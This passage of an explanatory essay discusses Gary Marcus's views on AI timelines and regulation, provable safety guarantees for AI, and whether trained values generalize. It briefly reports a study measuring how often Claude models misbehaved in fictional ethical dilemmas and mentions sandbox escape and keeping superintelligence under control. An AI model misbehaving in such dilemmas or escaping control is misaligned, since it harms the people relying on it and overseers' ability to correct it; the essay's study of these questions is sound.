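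Forecasts have also shortened. An earlier interview that Patel held with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu has a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil's median forecast for full automation is now 14 years away. Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam by the end of 2027, which would come close to completing one of the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus writes that it is not yet true that machines are superintelligent, "though presumably true eventually", but he gives no date. So the best-known symbolic critic does not deny that superintelligence is possible, and he cannot use the critique to predict when it will arrive.

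### Why a sceptic can want strict rules

An AI system can do harm without being very intelligent. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 actions, and its copies take a million actions a day, they will make 100 serious mistakes a day. How bad these are depends on what the agent has access to. Marcus argues for regulation on the grounds that machines are too unreliable, not too smart, and that people are giving them too much power anyway. He considers human extinction unlikely (his "p(doom) is low") because people are so widely spread and would fight back. But he says his "p(dystopia) is high", and he worries about engineered pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or worsens, and attacks on infrastructure.

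Marcus's opinion of GPT-6 Astra shows how scepticism can add to worry about AI's risks. He wrote that without knowing how the system worked, he was less sure what it could do and what new risks it might bring.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Marcus opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country is too broad and would leave the United States behind, and that the bill focuses too much on hypothetical risks. But he accepts that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, and repeats the call for a federal AI agency that he made to the Senate in 2023. He also endorses a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that would let companies build more capable and autonomous systems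 only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they can control them.

Six days later Marcus went further and called for a public boycott of generative AI. He wanted companies to stop building, or at least deploying, systems that nobody can trust, and the United States to make a deal with China. He also said he had lost faith in the government. At the end of the month, on the day technology executives met President Trump, Marcus argued in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus also found the White House's safety frameworks insufficient.

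None of this requires believing that networks lack symbols. Someone who thinks networks reason well but pursue the wrong goals could support the same agency and test. Timelines matter more for deciding what regulators should look at first. If Christiano's estimate of one chance in three is anywhere near right, a rule about superintelligence is not a distraction from present harms, contrary to what Marcus suggests.

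### Rules and proofs

Marcus's technical remedy is to make determinism "the central mission". He points out that no search engine or route planner has ever broken out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which engineers run untrusted software. But a deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, and that output can be wrong. Route planners are harmless partly because they can only suggest routes. A deterministic program with access to a power station could do serious damage.

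The critics value classical software mainly because people can state a rule and prove that a program follows it. Suppose a neural network controls a pump that fills a 100-litre tank at up to two litres a minute. Engineers add a short program that switches the pump off for the next minute whenever the tank holds more than 98 litres. If the tank holds 98 litres or less, it will hold at most 100 a minute later, and if it holds more, the pump is off and the level cannot rise. Engineers can therefore prove, without understanding the network, that a tank that starts within its limit will never overflow, whatever the network does.

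Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this approach to powerful AI. It has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the tank, it says that only the pump can raise the level, and by how much.
- **A safety specification** says which effects are acceptable, such as any level up to 100 litres.
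- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Bengio, Marcus's opponent in Montreal, is one of the co-authors, so the strategy appeals to people on both sides of the argument about symbols.

The main objection is that the proof covers only the model. If rain gets into the tank or the sensor sticks at 90 litres, the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct. Engineers can allow for rain and faulty sensors, but a household robot or an agent on the internet will meet far more situations than anyone can list. Cyc's developers had the same difficulty when they tried to write down common sense.

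Human values are even harder to specify. "Never manipulate the user" has no measurable limit like 100 litres, because the same sentence can be honest advice to one person and pressure on another. Specifications can go wrong even in mathematics, as the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. Advocates can reply that a guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out, and that it is worth having even if it covers only a few dangerous actions.

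AI can now write formal proofs millions of lines long, which removes part of the difficulty. That makes the strategy more practical for software and some machinery, where people can say precisely what they want. It helps much less with deciding what to prove about an assistant that talks to the public. Researchers might also learn to check the variables they have found inside networks, but so far they can read these variables only in simple tasks.

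### Can a network learn a principle?

If people cannot write a value down as a formula, they have to teach it, which again raises the question of how the model will generalize. A model that learns not to lie from a thousand stories about offices might have learned "don't lie" or "don't lie in offices". Both rules fit the training data, just as two rules fitted Marcus's even numbers.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested ways of teaching the broader lesson to older versions of Claude. They measured how often a model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training it on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its results on separate audits of its behaviour. Training it instead to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. It also helped to train on stories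 of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

Critics would expect direct training to fail, as it did, with a learner that stays close to its examples. They would find it harder to explain why training on advice worked. That success does not prove that the model represents a principle and applies it to every case, since a general shift in the character it plays could have the same effect. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would have to edit the supposed principle inside the network, as Li and Webb did with abstract roles.

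Such success isn't typical either. Jack Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

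Adding explicit rules would not remove the need for this kind of training. A hospital could give its chatbot a filter that applies the rule "never reveal a patient's diagnosis" to every message. But the filter would also have to recognise that "she starts chemotherapy on Monday" reveals a diagnosis, and the hospital would probably use a neural network for that.
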